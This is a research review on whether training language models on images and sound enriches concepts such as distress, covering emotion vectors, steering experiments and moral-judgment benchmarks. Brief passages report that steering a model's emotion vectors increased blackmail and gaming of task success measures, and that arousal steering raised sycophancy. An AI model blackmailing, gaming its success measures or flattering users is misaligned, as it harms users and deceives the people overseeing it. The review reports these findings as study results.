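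Experiments that strengthened v support the same conclusion. In one test on Qwen3-VL-8B, removing v lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 28.7 points, but amplifying it raised accuracy by 3.3 points at most. At the most sensitive layer, removal lowered the score by 75.7 points, and amplification changed no score by more than 1.2 points. In Chameleon-7B, amplification also made navigation worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models already use the direction about as fully as they can. Another possibility is that later layers work properly only when the value along v is within its normal range.

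The multimodal version of Qwen2.5 was no better at counting shapes than the text-only version, as we would expect if Qwen2.5 already had the relevant structure before it was trained on images.

The tasks also differ in that navigation questions use words such as "left" and "forward", while the shape task uses coordinates to two decimal places, which captions rarely contain. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports that multimodal models did beat their backbones on a benchmark of spatial questions in words. The scores were 45.5% to 42.6% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair and 42.1% to 37.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-8B. Visual training may help with everyday descriptions of space but not with geometry, although gains of three or four points could also come from other parts of the additional training.

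The way developers add vision could matter too. Singh and colleagues tested models with attached encoders. Chameleon and Emu3 instead learned from mixed tokens, which may change a backbone more than attaching an encoder does. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that visual training barely changed the arrangement of Qwen's vocabulary. But Qwen3-VL also has an attached encoder and was among the models most affected by ablation, and the LLaMA control can't show that Chameleon's structure came from images. Nobody has yet given the shape task to both a model trained on mixed tokens and a matched text-only model.

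The null result on shapes is more direct evidence about whether images enrich concepts, because it comes from comparing models trained with and without images. The ablations are good evidence that some models need v to answer questions about space, but not that those models learned the structure along v from images.

### Better reading without mental pictures

Training on images can also improve a model's handling of text for reasons unrelated to how things look. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and asked them to retrieve one fact, sometimes by combining two statements. A picture wouldn't help answer these questions, but in one comparison Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on images, got 76.0% right, while the text-only Qwen3-8B got 62.6%.

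To find out why, the researchers trained a small model on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to find answers by their position in the list, which failed on longer lists, where accuracy averaged 37.2%. They then continued its training with pictures of the shapes. Position is unreliable in pictures, so the model began matching items by content, and it kept doing so when it was given text again. Accuracy on the longer lists rose to 69.5%. Adding blank tokens to text-only training, which also makes position less predictable, raised accuracy to 57.5%, so part of the benefit didn't require images.

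Another possible explanation for some of the ablation results is that the direction v helps the model keep track of which property belongs to which thing, whether or not the model forms anything like a picture. Besides spatial questions, removing v disrupted questions about which colour each object had after a series of repaintings. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on these fell from 96% to 44% after 12 changes. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, removing v reduced recall of objects' colours and materials from 100% to 29%, even though the descriptions contained no spatial relations. All these tasks require the model to match properties to things. A model that got better at this might also get better at tracking which character in a long story is distressed, without having a richer concept of distress.

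### How far the ablation results reach

Zhang and colleagues built v differently for different models because images enter them in different ways, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable across models. Even within Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss on coloured objects grew from 28.6 points to 78.0 when they built v from photographs instead of random pixels.

The researchers also tried several versions of the method. For Chameleon-30B, seven ways of building the direction had no selective effect before a version based on real images in full sequences did. For some models, they tried several values of α and kept the smallest that hurt spatial questions without damaging everything else. Choosing α this way favours the expected result, so they repeated the choice on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The difference remained, at 20.0 points for Emu3 and 9.6 for Janus-Pro. Liquid was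 more sensitive to α. When they intervened on its last seven layers together, raising α from 0.50 to 0.55 increased the loss on navigate from 10 points to 46.

The damage was not limited to spatial tasks. In BAGEL, the intervention also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on Navigate hardly changed in Qwen3-VL-8B, and in Qwen3-VL-32B it rose by 39.3 points in one test and fell by 13.4 in another.

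Neither study tested feelings or values. The closest results come from running Chameleon-7B on 27 varied tasks, where removing v lowered accuracy at detecting sarcasm from 47% to 41% and raised accuracy at judging what caused an event from 20% to 28%. The model did no better than guessing on either task before v was removed, so these changes are weak evidence about social understanding. A description of someone in distress also leaves more open than a list of coordinates, which fully specifies a picture. For example, "she sat by the window and didn't answer" fits many facial expressions, and a model that pictured one of them might still misjudge how she felt.

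## Emotion and other abstract concepts, with distress as the test case

Researchers can't compute whether a silent woman by a window is distressed, as they can compute where a walker ends up. Studies of emotion in AI models therefore start from material with a known emotion, such as stories about a frightened character, and look for a pattern inside the model that the examples share. Much of this work uses only text, so it gives some idea of how well a model can represent emotions without pictures.

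### Emotion vectors from text

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found "emotion vectors", directions in the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. Pushing the model's state along these vectors changed its preferences and made some kinds of misbehaviour more common, including blackmail and gaming the measure of success on a task. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, so its emotion vectors can't show what a model learns from text alone.

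Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same structure in two smaller models. Apertus-8B is a text-only model, while Gemma-4-E4B also takes images. For each of the 171 emotions, the researchers had a model write nine short stories about a character who feels it. The instructions ruled out naming the emotion, so the stories had to convey it through actions, bodily sensations, tone of voice and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories through the model they were studying and averaged its internal state over every word. If u is this average, the emotion vector is

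$$v = u - \sum_{k}(u\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where the p_k are the main directions along which the model's state varies across 40 neutral stories. This is the same operation as ablating a direction, repeated for several directions, and it removes what stories have in common whatever their emotion.

The researchers next found the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most and compared each emotion's position on it with human ratings of valence. They compared positions on the second-strongest direction with ratings of arousal. The table gives the best correlation at any layer for the two open models, alongside the figures Sofroniew's team reported for Claude.

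| Model | Input it accepts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text and images | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Text and images | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Apertus-8B | Text | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The text-only model comes close to the other two on valence and matches Gemma on arousal. The three models differ in too many ways for the small gaps to mean much, and picking the best of 31 or 40 layers inflates the open models' results. In Gemma, the valence correlation fell from 0.83 at one layer to 0.14 at the next, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed. The valence information was probably still present, but it no longer lay along the strongest direction.

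The results for arousal also depended on the source of the stories. Both models reached correlations above 0.4 with stories by Gemma, but neither got much above 0.2 with stories by Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to how agitated the characters are.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, none of which takes images. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments and fitted one axis for valence and another for arousal. On these axes the emotions form a rough circle, much like the one psychologists have drawn from human judgments. Correlations with the ratings used for the fit were high (up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal), but 27 emotions are few enough to fit easily. A harder test used 44,728 single words that were not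 used in the fit. Llama's positions for these words correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal.

The structure also holds across very different kinds of writing. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) built emotion directions from sentences that a model had rewritten to express different feelings, and compared them with directions from eight human-written datasets, including Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In Llama 3.1 and two other model families, directions for the same emotion had average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. But probes trained on the rewritten sentences named the right emotion in the human texts less than half the time on average, so a model can represent fear in a consistent direction that is still not much help in deciding whether a particular sentence expresses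 fear.

### What the vectors do

Correlations show that the model contains the information, and steering tests whether that information affects what the model writes. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its internal state while it is running. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards pleasant feeling, the valence of its answers rose by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and when they steered it towards unpleasant feeling, valence fell by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised arousal by 0.50. But steering towards pleasantness raised arousal by almost as much (0.49), so valence and arousal are less independent in the model's writing than on the diagram.

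Higher arousal also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Words such as "sure" and "sorry" have their own positions on the two axes, so steering makes some of them more likely, and once the model has written "sure", it tends to continue by agreeing. If they are right, an emotion vector can change how a model responds to a distressed user without changing its understanding of her distress.

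Strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had three people rate text steered towards joy and anger. The raters saw a large shift in emotional tone, and the text steered towards joy stayed mostly coherent. Steering towards anger produced extreme profanity and degenerate text, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

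Together these studies are good evidence that a model can organise emotions roughly as people do without training on pictures. Pictures or sound could help more with matching people's ratings of arousal. However, people agree with each other less about arousal than about valence, so some of the models' shortfall on arousal comes from inconsistency in the human ratings.

### Stories, faces and scenes

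Researchers can also extract emotion vectors from a vision-language model by showing it pictures. Xing, Liu and colleagues (*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, 2026) studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They compared vectors from three sets of stories, two collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits and generated scenes. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state over the examples and subtracted the average for all six emotions, so the vector represents how that emotion differs from the others.

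Within one model, the story vector and the picture vector for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, or an angle of 72 to 81 degrees. They were still much more similar than two random directions would be. In 4,096 dimensions, which is typical for models of this size, random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

Story and picture vectors can be arranged the same way even when the cosine between matching vectors is low. Suppose a model's story vector for happiness points east, its story vector for anger points north, and both picture vectors are rotated 75 degrees counterclockwise from their story counterparts. Each story vector then has a cosine of 0.26 with its picture counterpart. But happiness and anger are at right angles in both sets, and a single rotation lines up both pairs.

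Xing and colleagues tested for this kind of match by finding the best rotation for five emotions and applying it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the generated pictures, the cosine for the held-out emotion rose to between 0.29 and 0.53, above the level expected from shuffled data in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB it was 0.08 to 0.21 and exceeded the shuffled level in only four of nine comparisons. The test is fairly easy because the vectors are measured from a shared average, so five of them nearly determine the sixth. Shuffled pairs have the same advantage, though, so beating them is evidence of a real correspondence.

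In the steering experiments, the researchers added an emotion vector at every position where the model was processing part of a face, scaled to half the length of a typical internal state. In Qwen3-VL, a vector from AffectNet faces raised the log-probability of its emotion by 4.96, which multiplies the probability by about 140, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions by 1.43 on average. Vectors from stories worked about as well in all three models. A vector learned from stories about fear could therefore make the model identify a photographed face as fearful. The effect was fairly specific, since steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of RAF-DB faces but the predicted gender for only 2%.

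So these models seem to use related concepts of fear when reading stories and when looking at faces. But the concept may have already formed during text-only training, and visual training may only have taught the model to connect faces to it. The comparison covers only vision-language models, so it can't show whether visual training changed the concept itself. Running the same stories through Qwen3-VL-8B and the text-only Qwen3-8B would be an easy first check.

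Distress isn't one of the six emotions, though it overlaps with fear and sadness. A model could separate those two well and still confuse distress with exhaustion. The choice of pictures also matters a good deal. Xing and colleagues compared how the six emotions related to one another, and found that the results agreed closely between two different models given the same material (a median of 0.95 in representational similarity analysis) but less well when one model was given different material (0.66). RAF-DB faces put disgust nearer to happiness and fear nearer to anger than the other sources did. What a model learns about distress may likewise depend heavily on the source of its pictures.

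### Emotional videos and the brain

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published claim that emotion concepts need more than text, in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*. They applied the odd-one-out task to 2,180 short videos that evoke emotions. Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million judgments from the videos themselves, and Llama 3.1, a text-only model, made 5.5 million from captions. The researchers reduced each model's judgments to 30 numbers per video and compared the resulting arrangements of the videos with brain scans of five people who had watched them.

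Qwen2-VL's arrangement matched the scans better than Llama's did, and better than arrangements built from people's ratings of the videos on 34 emotion categories and 14 other scales. Du and colleagues conclude that a model needs sensory grounding to develop a conceptual framework for emotion that truly matches the brain's.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the models didn't receive the same input. Llama 3.1 received captions, while Qwen2-VL received the video that people watched in the scanner. A caption might mention a man on a bicycle and a cliff but leave out how close his wheel is to the edge. Some of Qwen2-VL's advantage was in visual areas of the brain, where video input should help most, although it also appeared in areas linked to social understanding. The models also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so even identical input would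 not have isolated the effect of visual training.

Testing Qwen2-VL on captions alone would show how much of its lead came from watching. Comparing it with Qwen2, its text-only relative, on the same captions would show what visual training contributed. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison using the brain activity of people reading science articles, and found almost no average difference in how well the two models predicted it.

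Other results in the video study give less support to multimodal training. When Du and colleagues used the arrangements to guess which emotion people had reported for a video, the top three guesses included the right answer 72.4% of the time for Llama and 70.1% for Qwen2-VL. Llama missed some distinctions that Qwen2-VL made, such as romance versus sexual desire, and anxiety in videos of extreme sports. Llama's 30 dimensions were also less connected to one another. But it could often identify which visible thing in a scene would cause a feeling, and the researchers accept that language contains a great deal of sensory knowledge.

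The study also concerns a slightly different concept, because its ratings record what viewers felt rather than what the people on screen felt. A clip of a stranger sobbing might make a viewer feel sympathy or embarrassment, and a model could predict those reactions well without being good at judging what the stranger felt.

### Justice, danger and other concepts without a look

Distress has a typical look, unlike many abstract concepts. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 20 abstract concepts, including justice and danger, from photographs. For each concept, they took pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in the model's internal state. They then added this vector to the internal state while the model answered an unrelated prompt, and checked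 whether the concept appeared in the answer. They did the same for objects, visual styles and emotions.

Across six vision-language models, steering at the best layer succeeded 75% of the time for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for styles and 25% for abstract concepts. Emotion vectors worked best in the middle layers, while vectors for abstract concepts worked best near the end. Deng and colleagues infer that the models have no dedicated place for abstract concepts and build them from other features in the late layers.

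The low score could have simpler explanations. Photographs of justice usually show things associated with it, such as a courtroom or a pair of scales, so the vector may mostly represent those things. The measure also favours concepts that people name when they describe pictures. Unlike "justice", "happy" fits easily into a description of almost any scene with a person in it. Without vectors from text, we can't tell whether the models have a weak concept of justice or a strong one that photographs are bad at evoking.

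If a model can get a usable vector from photographs for sadness but not for justice, visual training probably helps more with distress than with most abstract words. It should help most with the parts of distress that resemble the basic emotions, and less with the parts that involve circumstances, such as being in trouble and unable to get out of it.

### What comes to mind

People asked to list what comes to mind for an abstract word often mention feelings and bodily states. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models this task, with 293 abstract nouns in one experiment and 236 abstract words in another. They sorted the answers into categories such as sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and verbal associations. Then they checked whether models and people used each category for the same words.

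In a hypothetical example, a person given the word "distress" might list "tight chest", "crying", "my mother's illness" and "panic", while a model might list "suffering", "anxiety", "hardship" and "trouble". All four of the model's answers are reasonable, but three are near-synonyms.

Chlapanis and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few internal states and emotions. In the first experiment, the best correlation between a model and people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second, the figures were 0.36 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

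When the researchers instead asked for ratings of how strongly a word relates to, for example, emotion or colour, the best model reached 0.76. The paper puts the human ceiling for this task at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the remaining gap is either modest or negligible. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but don't produce it unprompted, which in this report's terms means they do better on coverage than on use. Some features inside Gemma 3 tracked the ratings quite closely, and strengthening one of them raised the share of internal states in the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points.

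Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that larger models or better text-based training will close the gap. But many of the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the Gemma 3 models, accept images. The two models that scored best in the first experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-8B, do not. The results also allow a rough comparison within the Qwen3 family. The table gives each model's correlation with people.

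| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Internal states and emotions only | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Listing, abstract words in second experiment | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Listing, concrete words in second experiment | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ratings, all scales | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

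The text-only version did better on every measure except concrete words, where the vision-language version matched or slightly beat it. The largest differences in the first experiment were in internal states and emotions, the category that matters most for distress. The two versions also had different training after their initial stage, which can easily change how a model answers a request for free associations, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the results don't support the idea that visual training makes a model more likely to produce associations about feelings. Pezzelle and colleagues (2021), whom Chlapanis and colleagues cite, similarly found that training with images brought models closer to people on concrete word pairs but did little for abstract ones.

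### What sound could add

A voice may convey arousal, the aspect of emotion that text-based vectors capture worst. A transcript of "I'm fine" leaves out the pitch, pace and pauses that might contradict it. A model that takes in sound can use them, so training on speech clearly helps a model recognise distress in a recording, if only because a text-only model can't process the recording at all.

It is less clear how much the sound adds to the words. In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner and colleagues (2023) took models trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech and fine-tuned them to predict a speaker's valence, arousal and dominance. The models predicted valence well largely because they had learned to pick up what speakers were saying, without being given transcripts. Tone of voice seems to matter more for arousal. On a helpline call, a shaking voice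 might show how agitated the caller is, while her words show whether the cause is good or bad.

None of this means that the model processes the written word "distress" any differently. The sound models described so far don't provide enough evidence to tell. ImageBind's text encoder was frozen, CLAP may have lost its ability to process ordinary language, and Harwath and colleagues had no version of Gemma 4 12B trained without sound for comparison.

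A proper test would compare a language model trained on recordings with an otherwise identical model trained on transcripts of those recordings, using only written text to test both. If training on speech enriches the concept of distress, the gain should be larger for arousal than for valence, which models already learn well from text.

### Cues that mislead

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research on faces and concluded that people show the same emotion in different ways across situations and cultures, and that similar facial movements can go with different emotions. People cry at weddings, for example, and smile through bad news. Intense feelings can be especially hard to read from the face. When Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point, the viewers could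 tell winners from losers by the body but not by the face alone.

Training on photographs with emotion labels has this problem too. Someone who labels a stranger's face "sad" usually knows only what the picture shows, so a model trained on the labels learns what people take for sadness. This helps it predict what an onlooker would conclude, but gives it no examples of people who were distressed and looked calm.

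What a cue means also depends on how common distress is in the situation. In an invented example, 30% of distressed people are in tears, as are 5% of everyone else. If half the people in a hospital corridor are in distress, then someone crying there is distressed with probability

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.30}{0.5\times 0.30 + 0.5\times 0.05} = 0.86$$

If only 1% of wedding guests are in distress, the same calculation gives a 0.06 probability that a crying guest is in distress. In both places, 70% of the distressed people aren't crying. A model that recognizes tears perfectly will still make many mistakes about distress unless it also knows about hospitals and weddings, and it can learn a lot about those from text.

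If most images of tears in a model's training data have captions about grief, the model may treat tears in a story as stronger evidence of distress than they are. Videos with sound and a surrounding story should mislead it less than cropped faces, since they show what happened before the tears and sometimes the moment when a smile drops. But people can control their voices as well as their faces, and a recording of someone hiding distress well may contain no sign of it.

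### A direct test of the distress claim

The claim is that seeing and hearing distress gives a model a richer concept of it, even when the model is working only with text. A direct test would start with several copies of one text-only model and train each further on a different version of the same material, namely films and home videos with written descriptions and transcripts. Training would need to be able to change all the language model's weights.

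| Copy | Descriptions and transcripts | Images and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Replaced by the same amount of other writing | None |
| Words only | Yes | None |
| Mismatched | Yes | From other videos |
| Matched | Yes | From the right videos |
| People hidden | Yes | From the right videos, with faces and bodies blurred and voices muted |

The words-only copy controls for what the model could learn by reading the descriptions, and the mismatched copy controls for side effects of processing images. Buzeta and colleagues showed that processing images can improve how a model finds facts in a list. If the matched copy beats both, the content of the images and sound made the difference. If it also beats the copy with people hidden, the faces, bodies and voices were responsible rather than the background, such as hospital corridors.

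The test would use only text. Good items could come from first-person accounts in which the writer says how she felt, with that statement removed, so the correct answer would come from her and not from an onlooker. Some items would reveal the feeling through visible signs, such as fidgeting, and others through audible ones, such as a long pause before "of course". Others would give only the cause, or only bodily sensations such as nausea. Another set would use misleading cues, such as tears at an airport reunion or a cheerful speech by someone who has just had terrible news.

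Each of the three senses of "richer" needs its own measurement. For coverage, probes could test whether the vector for a sentence about distress contains details of posture and voice that the sentence leaves out. For fit, researchers could compare the model's arrangement of words such as "distress", "exhaustion", "embarrassment" and "relief" with people's similarity judgments. For use, they could ask the model who in a story needs help, without mentioning emotion in the question. They could then remove the directions added by matched training and see whether the model's answers get worse.

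A higher score on everything would not be enough, because better general reading would produce it too. The gain should be larger for visible and audible cues than for causes. For visible cues, the number to look at is

$$G = (M_{\text{visible}} - W_{\text{visible}}) - (M_{\text{cause}} - W_{\text{cause}})$$

where M is the accuracy of the matched copy and W that of the words-only copy. If the matched copy scores 78% on visible cues and 81% on causes, and the words-only copy scores 74% and 80%, then G is 3 points. Accuracy on the misleading items must not fall, or the model has only learned to trust appearances more.

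An effect of 3 points would be in line with the better-controlled results for objects and colours, but detecting it takes a large test. Suppose that exactly one of the two copies is right on 20% of items. With 4,000 items of each kind, the standard error of G is about 1 point, so a true effect of 3 points would be detectable. With 400 items of each kind, the standard error would be about 3 points, as large as the effect itself. Each copy would also need several training runs, because gains this small can vary considerably from run to run, as Bylinina's did.

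Images may help less once a model has trained on a lot of text. Running the whole comparison from an early, a middle and a late stage of text training would show whether images and sound add something that text never supplies, or only something that more text would supply later.

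## What multimodal training adds to a model's understanding of human values

The argument that multimodal training helps teach models human values depends on several linked claims. Many values concern states such as distress, so a model needs concepts of those states to learn the values. Training on images and sound improves those concepts, which makes the values easier to learn, and a model that understands a value is more likely to act on it.

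Even if visual training improves a model's concepts, better concepts improve value learning, and better value learning improves conduct, each step may pass on only part of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that visual training improves concepts by 0.2 standard deviations, that a one-standard-deviation improvement in concepts improves value learning by 0.5 standard deviations, and that the same improvement in value learning improves conduct by 0.5 standard deviations. Conduct would then improve by only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations, which few experiments could detect.

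Some evidence suggests that training on images enriches a model's concepts. In the better-controlled comparisons, multimodal models scored about one to three points higher than matched text-only models, mostly on visible properties. None of those comparisons tested understanding of human values.

### Shared concepts before shared values

Rane and colleagues use an example about juice to illustrate how values depend on concepts. A young child watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and thinks the tall glass has more. The child and the adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume.

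A narrow concept of distress could cause the same kind of problem. If a model has learned to help people in distress but its concept of distress covers only people who cry, it will overlook a man who has gone quiet after a car crash. Teaching the model more firmly that distress matters wouldn't help him, because it would only strengthen the model's tendency to help people who cry.

However, shared concepts don't guarantee shared values. Rane and colleagues themselves point out that people see the world in similar ways but often disagree violently about values.

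Some values also depend on visible states much more than others. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into six foundations. The sight and sound of suffering, distress or need trigger one of these, Care. Cheating triggers another, Fairness, but a photograph of a student handing in an essay looks the same whether or not she wrote it.

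Rane and colleagues go further and call concept alignment fundamentally multimodal. They draw on the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn words as placeholders, which gradually fill with meaning. They suggest that a language model's words could gain meaning in a similar way as the model learns from pictures and other sensory data.

The examples Rane and colleagues give don't establish that multimodal training gives models richer concepts. Imagen, an image generator, used a fixed text encoder, so training on pictures could teach it to draw an apple but could not change the encoder's vector for "apple". Training did update the text encoder in Parti, another image generator. PaLM-E, a robot model built on a language model, did well at robot tasks and at tasks combining images and text, but it had sensory input during both, so these results don't show whether its word representations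 improved. Rane and colleagues argue that they did, but report no experiment testing this.

They also accept that grounding often isn't enough for complex concepts like love or democracy, and that people align their concepts partly by talking to each other. A text-only model can do some of this too. When a user writes that her mother is "distressed", the model can ask whether she means upset or in pain.

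### Learning values from feedback

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like concepts make values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on each of ten scales, including morality, compassion and fairness. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

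The learner was a simple statistical program playing a bandit task, a game in which an agent sees only the rewards for the actions it chooses. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose from ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of its choice. It learned from 25 actions, then chose among 25 others without feedback. Wynn and colleagues also counted how often it chose actions rated below 50, since a system that learns from people should do little harm while it learns.

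The program didn't read the descriptions. It received a table of similarities between them from one of 20 language models and used the table to predict the ratings of untried actions. If K contains the similarities among the known actions, K\* their similarities to the new ones, and y the known ratings, the predictions are

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

Suppose people rate "comfort a crying child" 90 and "laugh at a crying child" 10, or +40 and −40 from the midpoint. For simplicity, suppose also that these two actions are unrelated to each other. The new action is "make a grieving friend laugh". One model gives it a similarity of 0.6 to comforting the child and 0.1 to laughing at the child, so the prediction is 0.6 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 = 20, or a rating of 70. Another model gives it similarities of 0.2 and 0.5, because the new action and "laugh at a crying child" share the word "laugh". The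 prediction is then −12, or a rating of 38, so the program would avoid the new action.

The program generally did better when the language model's similarities were closer to people's. The table shows how strongly this closeness correlated with the program's average reward on new actions. The last column uses only the similarities between known and new actions, which the researchers' mathematical analysis had predicted would matter most.

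| Scale | All similarities | Known to new actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Difficulty was the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because people differ so much in what they find hard.

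The correlations come from only 20 language models, and the reported significance levels appear to count repeated runs with the same model as separate evidence. Experiments that changed the similarities directly are more convincing. When the researchers gradually blended a model's similarities with the human ones, the program improved for every model. In a control test that based the similarities only on the length of each description, the program's average morality score on new actions was 52, compared with 71 for human similarities, and it made 438 immoral choices instead of 18.

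Compassion, the scale closest to concern about distress, was harder to learn. Even with human similarity judgments, the program chose actions rated below 50 about 410 times in 1,000. Wynn and colleagues adapted the actions from a collection of examples about justice, so few of them may have been compassionate. People's general sense of which actions are alike may also miss some of what makes an action kind.

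Nine chat models also played the game directly, reading the actions as text. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1. The scores were already near the maximum, leaving little room for better concepts to improve them, so this game is too easy to show whether visual training would help a modern chat model.

People and models both worked only from words, so the study supports the link from concepts to values but doesn't show that images are needed. Training on pictures also wasn't necessary for fairly human-like similarities. The similarities from a small multilingual encoder trained on text had a correlation of 0.32 with people's, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4.

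For many of these actions, a picture would leave out the most important part. In one, a lifeguard rescues a distressed girl only because she was flirting. A photograph could show her distress and the rescue, but not the lifeguard's motive.

### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

Most moral tests that use images give one model the same problem in different forms. These tests measure how a picture changes the model's judgment, but they don't show how visual training changed its concepts.

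Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated over 84,000 versions of moral dilemmas for *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, many of them about sacrificing some people to save others. In text mode, the model received a short description. In image mode, it received a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description written into the picture. In caption mode, it first described the scene and copied out its text, then decided from what it had written.

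With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With images, it acted 30–35% of the time, however many people would be saved or sacrificed. LLaVA 34B acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly 100% of the time with images, again regardless of the numbers. For most models, captions gave much the same results as text.

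Images also weakened two moral constraints, one against harming someone as a means to an end and one against acting for one's own benefit. The table shows how much each feature changed the log odds that a model would act, so a negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

| Feature of the dilemma | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is the means | Llama 3.2 90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
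| Harm is the means | GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| The model benefits | LLaVA 34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

If LLaVA would otherwise act half the time, the prospect of benefiting would lower this to 46% with text and raise it to 61% with an image.

When choosing whom to save, the models strongly favoured people over animals and the young over the old with text, but most such preferences shrank towards zero with images. Yang and colleagues call this degradation, but with text the models also favoured women over men and the poor over the rich, and ignoring those differences might be fairer.

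Image mode added a scene and also turned the written description into pixels, so either change could have affected the models' answers. The word "distraction" in the title implies that the models understood the dilemmas and the scenes then swayed them. All six models could copy the words almost perfectly, but that doesn't prove they could reason from them as well as from typed text. Typing the description into the prompt beside the picture would separate the two effects.

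The shift varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers fairly consistently in all three modes, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. However, Gemini often refused to answer in text and caption modes but almost never in image mode, which suggests that its refusal training did not carry over to images.

Pictures can also help models judge wrongdoing. Yan and colleagues expanded 116 brief scenarios of wrongdoing into 1,160 and illustrated each with a generated picture of the main character talking in a speech bubble. They asked models to judge whether the behaviour was wrong, name the moral foundation it violated, and choose what the character should say. For comparison, they replaced the picture with a written description. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks. Guessing would score 0.381.

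| Model | Picture | Description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.728 | +0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.710 | 0.678 | +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.699 | 0.670 | +0.029 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.650 | 0.661 | −0.011 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.628 | 0.618 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.520 | 0.522 | −0.002 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.476 | 0.681 | −0.205 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 0.475 | 0.540 | −0.065 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 0.437 | 0.569 | −0.132 |
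| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | 0.433 | 0.620 | −0.187 |

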